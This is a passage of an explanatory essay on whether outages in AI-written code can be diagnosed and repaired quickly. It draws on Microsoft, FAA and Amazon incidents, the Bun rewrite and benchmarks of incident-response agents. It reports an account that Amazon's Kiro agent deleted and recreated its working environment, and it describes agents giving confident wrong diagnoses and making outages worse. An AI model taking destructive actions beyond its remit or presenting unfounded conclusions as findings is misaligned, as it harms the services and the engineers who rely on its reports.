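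TSB's platform was new, and the people who had built it were available throughout, so a company can need months to repair software even with its builders' help. In one respect, the platform resembled AI-written code more closely than a 1970s mainframe program does. It was a large amount of new software that TSB had not written and had no full description of, and some of the knowledge about it was spread among 85 outside suppliers.

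### What changes when an AI wrote the code

Ginac points out that nobody may ever have known the reasons behind AI-written code. This is probably its most important difference from an inherited program, and researchers have measured only part of it. Most engineers in the survey that Kerner described said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. The developers Krüger and Hebig studied knew their own code in much the same way. If the surveyed engineers are right about themselves, less understanding has been lost than one might fear.

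They may not be right, since nobody checked their answers. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built websites with AI and then answered questions about their own code. Those who had used a coding agent were substantially worse at recalling the code and at explaining its purpose than those who had used a chatbot. This suggests that people who hand a whole task to an agent may lose track of what the code is for as well as its details. But a student website is very different from a bank's payment system, and the study compared two ways of using AI, so it doesn't show how either group would have done with a stranger's code.

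Testing whether AI-written code is like other inherited code requires comparing it with unfamiliar code written by a human. Oertel and colleagues come closer to this comparison. Their participants looked for deliberately inserted errors in code they had written, code they had generated with a chatbot and code they had never seen. On average, they were faster with their own code than with the code they had generated. But for two of the three tasks, an AI model had also written the unseen code.

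Some companies have, by their own count, measured a rise in the volume of code, such as Anthropic's eightfold rise per engineer. The claim that this makes any one repair slower is an assumption. An engineer has to follow the path from the symptom to the cause, and that path need not be eight times as long in a system with eight times as much code. Duplication seems a more likely source of trouble. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis by the firm GitClear of millions of lines of code written between 2020 and 2024, in which the number of duplicated blocks rose eightfold. If the appointment company's faulty steps existed in six places, an engineer who corrected one of them would leave five in use. Programmers were taking up AI tools while duplication grew, but that doesn't prove that the tools caused it.

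The same analysis found that code churn, roughly the amount of code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it, had doubled. Faster change would speed up what Ginac calls divergence. What an engineer learned about a mainframe program five years ago is probably still true, while her knowledge of a program that agents alter every day may be out of date within a month. Keeping track of the changes may not help much. In the survey of open-source developers by Krüger and colleagues, those who said they closely tracked other people's changes to their files were no more familiar with those files than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that some of the developers who tracked changes only read the notifications. So there is evidence that code changes faster, but that this affects repairs is still an assumption. It is also an assumption, though a reasonable one, that a program that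 has run for decades has fewer latent defects left because everyday use has already triggered most of them.

AI-written code might also be easier to take over, because one model may write more uniformly than twenty people do. An engineer who has learned one part would then find the next part familiar. That uniformity is also an assumption. In 2025, an engineer at a leading AI company told Anderson and colleagues that AI can't see the existing code and so can't follow "the way things have been done". Coding agents now read the surrounding code before they change it, so that complaint may be out of date. But a company that switches models every few months could still end up with a mixture of styles.

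Anderson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Google's research group on software delivery that a 25% increase in the use of AI improves documentation and code review but lowers delivery stability by 7.2%, which means, roughly, that more releases cause failures. The estimate doesn't show whether the better documentation helps anyone in an outage. An AI model can describe what a program does, but it can give the real reason for a design only if somebody supplied it.

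Session logs may be the biggest advantage over inherited code. An agent's log can contain the instructions people gave it, the approaches it tried and the tests that failed, and few departing programmers leave such a complete record. At the appointment company, an engineer might learn from the log within minutes that nobody had told the agent what to do when a text message fails. So far this benefit is assumed, and it requires the company to keep the logs and link each one to the change it produced. An engineer also has to find the right log while forty clinics are waiting. Even a complete log contains only the reasons people gave the agent, so it won't explain why the clinics wanted the text message sent first if the engineer who asked for the new cancellation code didn't know.

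## The view that service can be restored before the fault is understood

The engineer at the appointment company may do better to get booking working again before reading the agent's log. Reliability engineers, who keep large services running, have a rule that they restore service first and explain the failure later. Google, for example, advises putting off the search for the cause of a major outage. People who rely on this rule think comprehension debt is less dangerous than it sounds, because t(diagnose) no longer counts against T.

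### What each method needs

The simplest method is to restart the program, but at the appointment company this restores service only until another fifty cancellations fail. The other methods can keep service running longer, but engineers have to prepare for them before anything goes wrong.

Engineers can roll back only if they have kept an earlier version that still works with today's data and suppliers. That version must also predate the fault, which is hard to be sure of when nobody knows the cause. If the engineer undid only last week's release, bookings would freeze again, because the faulty cancellation code is three weeks old. Going back a month would work, but it would also remove everything else the company has released since.

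Staged release limits how many users a new fault affects. Engineers install a new version on a few servers, watch them, and extend it to the rest in steps if nothing goes wrong. This catches only faults that appear while most servers still run the old version. The cancellation code would have passed a staged release, since every text message went through in the code's first three weeks.

A feature switch, or feature flag, is a setting that turns one part of a program on or off without installing a new version. Programmers have to build it in beforehand and keep the old code available. With one, the engineer could return to the old cancellation code in seconds, but she would first have to suspect cancellations, and she sees only frozen bookings. She could instead turn off every recent feature at once, if the clinics can do without them for a morning.

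Failover moves traffic from a failing copy of a service to another copy. The other copy needs enough spare capacity for the extra users and must not have the same fault. A second set of servers running the same cancellation code would also freeze after fifty failed cancellations of its own.

Isolation divides a service into groups that share as little as possible. Suppose the company split its forty clinics into four groups of ten, each with its own servers and database. If one database broke, the other thirty clinics could still take bookings. But if the text-message provider failed, all four groups would freeze, because the failure would trigger the same latent defect in each. Isolation also fails if something moves traffic from a broken group into a healthy one.

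Restoring from backup replaces damaged data with an earlier copy. Someone must have made that copy before the damage began, stored it where the same mistake can't destroy it and checked that it can be read back. Users lose whatever they entered after the copy was made. Restoring a backup wouldn't fix the frozen bookings, since the appointment data are intact.

Engineers can use most of these methods without understanding the faulty code, but they do have to understand the recovery tools, which are also software and can have latent defects. In September 2020, Microsoft released a faulty update to Azure AD, the service that signs users in to its other products. Microsoft normally sends a change to a test group that holds no customer data, then to four further groups over several days. According to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*, a latent defect in the release system sent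 this update to all the groups at once. Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but the automatic rollback failed because the records it relied on were corrupt, so they had to change the settings by hand. According to Microsoft's analysis, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020), it took about three hours to restore normal service for most customers. For most of that time, only 17% of sign-ins in the Americas succeeded.

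Engineers who understood the release system could still work around it. If an agent had written that system and nobody had studied it, the engineers might have had to learn it during the outage. So comprehension debt is probably more dangerous in recovery tools than in most other software.

### When undoing a recent change is enough

Restoring service first works best when the failure follows soon after a change. On 15 January 2026, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot failed in North America. Microsoft blamed a configuration change and reversed it. Forty-two minutes after acknowledging the problem, the company said it had resolved it, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*. In July, Microsoft 365, the company's email and office services, also failed. Rerouting traffic gave users some relief, and service returned for the vast majority after Microsoft undid a recent networking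 change, according to University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026).

Engineers can rarely restore service this way without knowing anything about the fault, because they have to choose which change to undo. When Outlook and other services failed on 1 March 2025, users began to complain at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time. Microsoft announced a "potential cause" at about 5:00 and confirmed at 7:02 that it had restored service by reversing a code change, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Outage*. The engineers therefore took up to an hour and a half to identify a likely cause and about two more hours to restore service. They needed to know which change caused the failure, but they could have worked out why later.

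Knowing what to undo doesn't guarantee a quick recovery either. In October 2025, an accidental configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to Microsoft's and its customers' services. The failure lasted from about 11:00 a.m. to 7:45 p.m., according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025). Engineers reloaded the configuration on many machines and restored traffic gradually. Much of that time was t(deploy), which doesn't shrink when engineers understand the code better.

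These are outages that people happened to report on, so they don't show what share of failures engineers can end this way. All four followed recent changes, but a latent defect may not cause a failure until months later, after many other changes.

### A day without Outlook

On 12 November 2026, people in more than 70 countries lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". Nobody has produced evidence that an AI system wrote the faulty code, so the case is evidence about recovery in general.

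The fault was in Microsoft's gateway, a large group of servers that accept users' connections and pass them to services such as Exchange Online. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix with a latent defect on these servers. Under heavy load, the defect caused lock contention, in which work stalls because many tasks are waiting for the same shared resource (iTnews, *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*). The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines, and the change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

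The times below come mainly from El Cronista (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report, and from the preliminary timeline in IT Masters Mag's *Reporte caída de Microsoft 365* (2026), converted from Mexico City time. The start and end of the main disruption come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Time from onset |
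|---|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moves automatically to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online | 15 h 13 min before |
| 16:03 | Monitoring detects a rise in connection problems | 17 min before |
| 16:20 | Users lose access to email | 0 |
| By about 18:20 | More than 80% of gateway servers are unresponsive | under 2 h |
| 19:20 | Engineers conclude that servers are missing, and that traffic has not surged | 3 h |
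| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers trace the failure to the handling of new connections | 8 h 10 min |
| 07:20 | An update that reverses the July change takes effect on part of the gateway | 15 h |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends | 23 h 50 min |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved | 35 h 55 min |

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service when the failure began. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated problem from the day before. Its final report of 20 November describes the missing capacity as part of a routine software deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Earlier accounts also applied the 80% figure to the whole gateway, while the final report applies it to North American servers, but neither difference changes the order of events.

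Automatic rerouting, which normally protects users from a broken server, then spread the failure. If a fraction f of the servers is out and the rest share the same total traffic equally, the load on each remaining server is

normal load ÷ (1 − f)

With 14% of the servers out, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic than usual. With half out it carries twice as much, and with 80% out, five times as much. This simplifies what happened, since the traffic didn't spread evenly at first and people whose connection fails tend to try again. But it shows why rerouting is so dangerous when heavy load triggers the defect. Each server that failed made the next failure more likely, although rerouting "is normally what makes the service resilient", according to Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary of the findings (quoted in Rediff's *Microsoft Massive Outage*, 2026).

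The gateway consists of thousands of units in separate regions, and the isolation between them should have stopped the cascade. It failed because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue", which he didn't describe. Once North America ran out of capacity, its traffic moved to other regions and overloaded servers there.

### Why the quick methods failed

Before they knew the cause, the engineers restarted servers, rerouted traffic and added capacity, but the servers kept failing. A restarted server still had the defect and immediately received a queue of connections. Mail servers outside Microsoft made this worse by repeatedly trying to deliver their messages, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*.

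Misjudgements also waste time. Microsoft first blamed "elevated load", then withdrew this some hours later when it found that traffic hadn't risen and that servers had dropped out. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft also announced that the problem was "fully resolved", but users soon found that it wasn't. Engineers who restore a service without knowing what broke it can't be sure whether the failure is over or has only paused.

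Rollback didn't help because the defect was months old. Lamanna wrote that the company's "normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change" ("flighting" is Microsoft's word for staged release). He didn't go into detail, but the way these tools work suggests why. The staged release had finished long before, so no group of servers was still running without the change. The most recent earlier versions had the defect too, and returning to the June version would presumably have undone every later change. To use a feature flag, the engineers would have had to know which of several months' changes to switch off.

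Microsoft rebuilt some servers with an earlier configuration while taking several other measures, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026). The fix that Lamanna credits was an update that returned the connection-handling code to its state before July. This update rolled back a single change, and the engineers could build it only after diagnosing the fault.

In the inequality's terms, detection took no time, because monitoring caught the problem before most users did. Diagnosis took at least 8 hours and 10 minutes, when engineers traced the failure to connection handling, and at most 15 hours, when the update was already working on some servers. Installing it on the rest took almost nine more hours. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. They did this in large blocks, sometimes more than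 half a region at a time, probably because a few servers returning alone would have received all the waiting traffic. So even if someone had known the cause at 16:20, Microsoft would have needed many hours to recover.

It isn't clear that poor understanding of the code caused the delay in diagnosis. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, described the response in a staff memo as a "fog of war". Diagnostic data were scattered across several tracking systems, and staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 group chats. They seem mostly to have lacked knowledge of what was happening in production, and a shared record of which explanations colleagues had already tested.

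Several technology executives nevertheless told Hindustan Times that the outage illustrates comprehension debt. Govind Rammurthy of the security firm eScan, one of the executives, proposed that no configuration change should reach production unless engineers can fully reverse it within minutes. Microsoft's July change might well have passed that test in July. By November it had become much harder to reverse, because other changes had followed it and nobody suspected it. Rammurthy's rule would have to apply for as long as a change stays in service, which is far harder to do.

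### What worked for Teams and email

Microsoft restored Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps without waiting for the failing gateway to be repaired. It moved them to another gateway, and they were working again sooner than Exchange Online, which handles too much traffic to move. Lamanna called Microsoft's two gateway systems "independent and heterogeneous", according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), meaning that they are separate and differ in design. Because the second gateway could carry these services, engineers didn't need to know what was wrong with the first. However, failover had also helped cause the outage by moving Teams onto Exchange Online's gateway 15 hours earlier.

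Teams' departure removed some of the extra load, but Exchange Online still didn't recover. Most of its servers were already down, and the few that came back received several times their normal share of the traffic. Undoing the event that triggers a cascading failure may therefore work in the first minutes but do little an hour later.

The engineers had some time because Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a delayed message for 24 hours before returning it to the sender. The outage lasted ten minutes less than that and left a large backlog, so some of the earliest messages would probably have expired under the 24-hour limit. During the outage, Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours, which lengthened T for those messages without repairing anything. It later reported that no business email was permanently lost. Some messages to personal mailboxes that nobody had used for more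 than 30 days did expire, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma*.

Other organisations had no such extension. IBTimes Australia describes cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain's health service, and cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Many organisations depended on the service, and the failure spread faster than Microsoft could restore it, so the failure met most of the definition of systemic collapse. It is less clear whether it caused lasting harm outside Microsoft, because most of the disruption news outlets described was delay.

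Microsoft now aims to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. It is unlikely to meet that target by fixing code, because an urgent fix in a separate incident took five to six days to reach all its servers. Installing fixes everywhere at once would be faster, but a bad fix would then affect every server, which staged release is meant to prevent. Microsoft's planned changes suggest that it is relying more on isolating failures. By the end of 2026, it intends to restrict Teams' failover to the regions where a problem occurs, and by March 2027 to give different services separate gateway capacity.

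### Grounding flights while the cause was unknown

Less than five hours after email returned on 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped all departures nationwide. At about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, switches and routers in the network that connects its control centres had become overloaded and started giving inconsistent data. Controllers shut down the affected systems as a precaution, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). The FAA ordered the stop at 3:54. It lifted the order at 8:15, after 4 hours and 21 minutes, according to an AFP report carried in HeadTopics' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop after rare grounding strands hundreds of thousands* (2026).

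Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that evening that officials were "still working on the details of what went wrong today", according to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026). He named an old part of the network as the probable cause because the fix had worked. The engineers evidently had a good enough idea of where the trouble was to act on it, and the result supported their guess. The FAA said it had tested its systems thoroughly before it let flights resume.

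The FAA had an advantage over Microsoft because it could hold back its traffic, while Microsoft couldn't tell the world's mail servers to stop retrying. Planes on the ground stay there until a controller releases them, so engineers could test the network under light load and then let flights return in stages. Planes that haven't taken off can also wait safely. More than 3,500 were already in the air when the order came, and they flew on to their destinations or landed elsewhere, according to 444's *Feloldották az órákig tartó országos felszállási tiltalmat az Egyesült Államokban* (2026).

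Stopping still disrupted travel well beyond the four-hour outage. By 8:45 p.m., airlines had cancelled more than 6,000 departures, and crews and aircraft were in the wrong cities. Analysts expected schedules to take several days to recover.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Neither of the November failures shows whether engineers can restore a service when an AI system wrote the faulty code. Two sets of incidents at Amazon might show this, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about AI's part in them. Ginac uses Amazon's problems only to illustrate his theory, which is sensible given this dispute.

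The newspaper reported in February 2026 that a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. By the newspaper's account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon attributed the incident to a person's mistake in setting access permissions and said it had affected a single service in one region.

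In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its engineers together after a series of outages, including failures of its online shop, and that an internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

Both accounts of the December incident could be largely true. An agent with too many permissions can delete something important, and so can a person, as Amazon pointed out. On either account, the damage would have come from an action the agent took, and engineers would have had to rebuild what was missing, without necessarily having to understand code an agent had written. The 13 hours therefore can't be used to measure how long people take to relearn such code, especially since neither side has said how much of that time was spent on diagnosis.

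Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame, while the Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the events. Amazon is in a much better position to know who or what wrote the code involved. It could settle most of the dispute by publishing a full timeline of each incident, with the origin of every relevant change.

### Which failures people can restore blind

Engineers have a good chance of restoring a service without understanding the fault if a recent change caused it and the data are intact, or if it affects only one copy of the service and another has room for that copy's users. The release history records when each change was released, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote it. In both cases, a service that runs AI-written code should be about as easy to restore as any other, provided that the company has prepared and tested its recovery tools.

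An old latent defect on every server is much harder to deal with, because there may be no healthy copy and no recent version without the fault. Engineers can still restore the service if they can remove whatever triggers the defect. At the appointment company, the website would stay up after a restart once the text-message provider had recovered, even if nobody ever learned why it had frozen. But the company would have to wait for that recovery, and the defect would remain and could freeze the website again.

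Restoring service without understanding the fault also does little about wrong results the program has already produced. Ginac's payment service, for example, keeps running while it charges some customers twice. Returning to an earlier version would stop further double charges, but the company would still have to work out which payments were wrong and refund them, which requires knowing what the fault did. Similarly, if a program has been corrupting records for weeks, engineers can't tell which backup is clean until they know when the corruption began.

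AI-written code could make old defects harder to fix by rolling back, because more changes may follow each one before it causes trouble. Suppose a company makes 10 changes a day and a defect stays hidden for 100 days. Going back to the last version without the defect discards about 1,000 changes. If coding agents raise the rate of change eightfold, roughly the growth in code per engineer that Anthropic reports, going back discards about 8,000. But if engineers use bisection to search the versions for the faulty change, they need about 13 tests instead of 10. They can then reverse that one change, if nothing written since depends on it.

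Testing each version to find where a failure began works only if engineers can reproduce the failure on demand. Microsoft's load tests ran on machines with too few cores and had passed the faulty version in July, so repeating them on each later version would not have revealed the fault.

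## The view that AI systems will diagnose and repair the code

The fourth group of forecasters expects coding agents to find and remove the cause of a failure, even when an old, hidden defect is on every server.

Suppose the engineer at the appointment company gives an agent access to the code, the logs and the database, and asks why bookings hang. The agent might list the fifty occupied connections and see that each one last handled a cancellation. It might then open the cancellation code and find that an error from the text-message provider skips the line that releases the connection. It could propose a fix, explain to her how a failed text message stops a booking, or rewrite that part of the program. This might take a few minutes, and it wouldn't matter that she had never studied the code. If agents can do this reliably, comprehension debt hardly affects t(diagnose).

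### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most striking demonstration so far is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory themselves. Bun leaked memory and sometimes crashed because some of its code released memory too early, twice or never. Another language, Rust, prevents most such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May.

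Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each translation, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. On the first day they added nearly 800,000 lines, none of which worked yet. Getting the program to compile and pass its tests took most of the remaining time. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

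Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a stake in the story. Willison (2026) checked part of it by searching the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun, so the translation is in everyday use.

This was planned work, and the old version of Bun kept running throughout. The agents also had an unusually clear definition of success. Bun's test suite contains about 60,000 tests with more than a million individual checks, and it is written in a third language, so it worked on both versions. An engineer in an outage may have no such tests and doesn't have 11 days, though she rarely needs to replace half a million lines.

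When agents repair software by rewriting it, a faithful translation copies the faults too. The agents copied a small counting error from Bun's Zig code, where projects could not trigger it. They also left a temporary value in the new code, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered the error, which crashed the program even though every test had passed. A freer rewrite might have left out the counting error, but it could also have dropped requirements that nobody had written down.

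Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version removes and 19 known regressions (things that stopped working), all since fixed. Rewriting therefore seems most useful when the faults come from a general weakness, such as the way a language handles memory. It is less useful when the program is based on a wrong idea of what its users need, since the new version may repeat the mistake.

Willison (2026) also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in "roughly a week or two". At that speed, Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again looks more practical than it did in 1985, though rewriting still looks too slow for an outage. Bun was also never dead in Naur's sense, since Sumner's team understood the Zig version. Sumner says anyone who understood that version can follow the Rust one because the translation is so literal.

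### How an agent investigates a failure

Sumner knew what kind of mistake he wanted to remove, but engineers handling an outage rarely do. Large online services consist of many small programs that call one another, so the part that shows errors is often not the part that failed.

These services produce four kinds of records. Metrics are measurements taken at intervals, such as requests per minute. Logs are lines of text that each service writes as it works. Traces show the path of a single request from service to service, and events record things like restarts. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave agents such records from past failures and examined in detail how several agents worked through one case.

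The case came from an online shop. A configuration fault had cut off the inventory service, so every call to it failed. It reported no errors of its own, since it no longer received any calls. The errors came from the shopping cart, which needed it. One agent, running on OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna, found the cause in 31 queries, which went roughly as follows:

1. It listed the records available.
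2. It counted failed calls by service and found that the cart was failing.
3. It searched the logs for error messages and found 1,291 lines that recorded a refused connection from the cart to inventory.
4. It measured inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.
5. It checked inventory's own logs and its place in the system, then named inventory as the cause.

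If the fault had been in the code, a coding agent would then have read inventory's source and recent changes, looked for the faulty lines and tested a fix.

Another agent identified the cart as the cause. The agent's designers had given it a set of fixed procedures to choose from, and the one it chose for this failure did not include checking the logs. An engineer who believed this answer might have restarted the cart several times before looking for another cause.

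### How often agents find the cause

Bi and colleagues ran their comparison on 90 recorded failures, with a median of 29 components that could have been at fault. An answer counted as correct if the first component the agent named was the one at fault. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, was right in 87.0% of cases on average over three runs, and the larger GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%. The results date from October 2026 and don't include the strongest models from Anthropic or Google. A quicker setup with Sol took 45 seconds per case and was right 85.6% of the time. If diagnosis in a real outage were this fast and accurate, the time it takes would add almost nothing to the inequality.

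Real outages are more complicated than these test cases. The researchers left out recordings that contained several faults or no visible evidence of the fault, and they told the agents which period to examine. The agents also only had to name the faulty component. At the appointment company, "the cancellation service" would have been a correct answer, but the engineer would still have had to find out what was wrong with it.

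Results from live incidents are lower. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's engineers with failures in the systems that rank and recommend content. The agent identified the exact cause in 45% of the scored investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Half of the time, its first useful hypothesis came within seven minutes. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Bi and colleagues, because finding an exact cause is harder than naming a component, and the evidence in a live incident changes during the search.

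Even so, engineers took about 52% less time to contain the harm after an incident was detected when they had Diviner's help. Meta didn't assign the agent to incidents at random, so the incidents handled without it may have been harder, or slower to contain for other reasons. If even half of the gain is real, it would matter a great deal in an outage. But Diviner's success depends partly on people who understand the systems. The engineers in charge of each service write diagnostic checks for it and must approve changes to the knowledge it uses. A company whose engineers lost this understanding would have less knowledge to give its agent.

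### From diagnosis to repair

An agent can find the right cause and still choose the wrong remedy. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Incident-Arena* on live copies of three applications, including a shop and a workplace chat service. They planted a fault, sent the application steady traffic and gave the agent an hour to fix the fault. To pass, the agent had to leave the application able to handle fresh traffic at normal speed and to keep working when the testers restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. The agent also had to keep protected data intact and change nothing outside the permitted area. It couldn't pass just by emptying a queue or switching off the traffic.

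The best of ten combinations of model and software succeeded in 64.3% of attempts across 20 tasks. That is impressive for a job that involves unfamiliar systems and took an average of 68 steps. But in October 2026, more than a third of those attempts failed, some because the agent never found the fault and others because the repair was incomplete or damaged something else.

Other tests that Fu and colleagues cite had worse results. In one, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

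Fu's agents had one fault to deal with and plenty of time. In a cascading failure, several things go wrong together and every minute matters. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) came closer to these conditions in September with *SRE-Marathon*. They introduced about 60 faults into a running application in an hour, so that around six were active at any time. They removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent had dealt with it, so T was in effect a few minutes per fault. An agent could look at the system every two minutes.

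None of the ten methods tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and the best one was a fixed set of rules with no AI model. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried three other remedies before going back to the earlier version. The testers removed the fault themselves two minutes later, before the repair could take effect. Several agents running on the model Kimi K2.5 left users worse off than doing nothing would have, in one case with 50% more disrupted traffic.

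Tian and colleagues deliberately made the test much harsher than a normal hour at work, and neither model they used, Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, was among the strongest available. Load also seems to matter a good deal. One agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when a run had five of them, and none when it had about sixty, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways. These results don't show that current agents are unable to repair anything in minutes. But nobody has yet shown that the strongest models do well when many faults overlap, which is the situation that worries people who fear a collapse.

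The two sets of results also point to different ways of building such an agent. In Bi's comparison, agents free to choose what to look at beat those with fixed procedures, while in Tian's test the best methods relied heavily on rules for grouping alerts. Bi's agents had the time of the failure and did not have to work quickly. Tian's had to interpret a stream of alerts from several faults at once, and rules may help more with that.

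### Teams that hand maintenance back to AI

Some programmers already rely on agents to repair code they don't understand themselves. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (July 2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools, then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The agent analyses and fixes the bug, and the team runs its existing tests to see whether anything else has broken.

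Only 53.9% of the survey respondents rated this practice effective, even though they make such tools and might be expected to believe in them. One interviewee had imagined an alternative in which a company keeps the specification, the tests and the means to run them, and has an agent generate the program again when needed. 67.1% of respondents rated that effective, and 83.5% thought it effective to have an agent stop and ask a person when it lacks some knowledge.

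Lyu and colleagues observe that handing maintenance back to AI lets a team work around its comprehension debt without reducing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. The code may also become harder for people to take over. Interviewees complained that agents add new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, duplicate code and leave old versions in place. One had found the same thousand lines in two places. An agent that reads quickly may cope with this for longer than a person could, but if the agent fails, the people who step in will face worse code than they would have a year earlier.

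The practice also depends on the tests. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Existing tests often become the standard by default, even if they are out of date.

### Wrong answers that sound right

A confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an engineer who gets no result keeps investigating, while one who gets a plausible false lead may follow it and lose time. In one of their examples, an agent queries a monitoring system for errors, the request times out, and the agent concludes that there were no errors. In another, the agent checks data from the wrong hour.

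In a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, 93% of leaders reported a misdiagnosis caused by AI error. A team that uses AI every day will eventually come across a bad diagnosis, so this figure doesn't show how often AI diagnoses are wrong.

An agent that is often right can still make the slowest repairs slower. Suppose engineers need 120 minutes to diagnose a certain failure by hand. It takes them 15 minutes to get an agent's answer and act on it, and if the answer is wrong, they spend another 60 minutes on the false lead before starting their own search. If the agent is right in a share p of failures, the average diagnosis takes

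15 + (1 − p) × (60 + 120) minutes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, diagnosis takes about 38 minutes on average with an agent that is right 87% of the time. With an agent that is right 45% of the time, it takes 114 minutes on average, still slightly faster than working by hand. But when the agent is wrong, diagnosis takes 195 minutes. If the engineers have only 150 minutes, they always succeed without an agent but fail 13% of the time with the better one. Engineers who drop a false lead sooner would do better.

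They could also search for the cause themselves while the agent works. At worst, diagnosis would then take about as long as it did before, and the agent might shorten it. This requires the company to have people who could find the fault unaided in a reasonable time, and because of comprehension debt, it may no longer have them.

A better remedy may be to make agents show their evidence. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which agents named the right cause 76% of the time but gave complete evidence for only 38% of their answers. Diviner has to link each finding to a record that engineers can look up, and Ghosh and colleagues give it an average score of 80% for how well the evidence supports its claims. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) scores agents on their evidence or chain of reasoning in 503 test cases, so that a lucky guess scores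 lower.

People also give wrong diagnoses. Microsoft's engineers first blamed their November outage on a rise in load that hadn't happened. The fair comparison is between an engineer with an agent and an engineer without one. Despite their limitations, Meta's results suggest that the agent helps on average.

### When the same model writes and checks the code

A second engineer is useful because she may notice what the first one missed. If one AI model writes the code, reviews it and later diagnoses its failures, it may miss the same thing each time.

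Sumner tried to prevent this by giving each reviewing copy of Claude only the changed code, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. These reviews caught real bugs, including one where the new code released memory that another part of the program was about to use and release again. So a model can find mistakes in its own work if it reviews that work without its earlier reasoning.

But 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both carried out an important instruction and checked for errors. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves the whole line out of the finished product. He doesn't say whether a different model or a person would have noticed the regressions, so we can't tell from this case how much the shared origin mattered.

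The figures from Bi and colleagues suggest that asking the same model again helps only a little. In 7% to 8% of the cases, Sol was right in some of its three runs and wrong in others. The figures also imply that more than half of its wrong answers came from cases it got wrong every time. Agreement between three runs therefore isn't strong evidence that the diagnosis is right.

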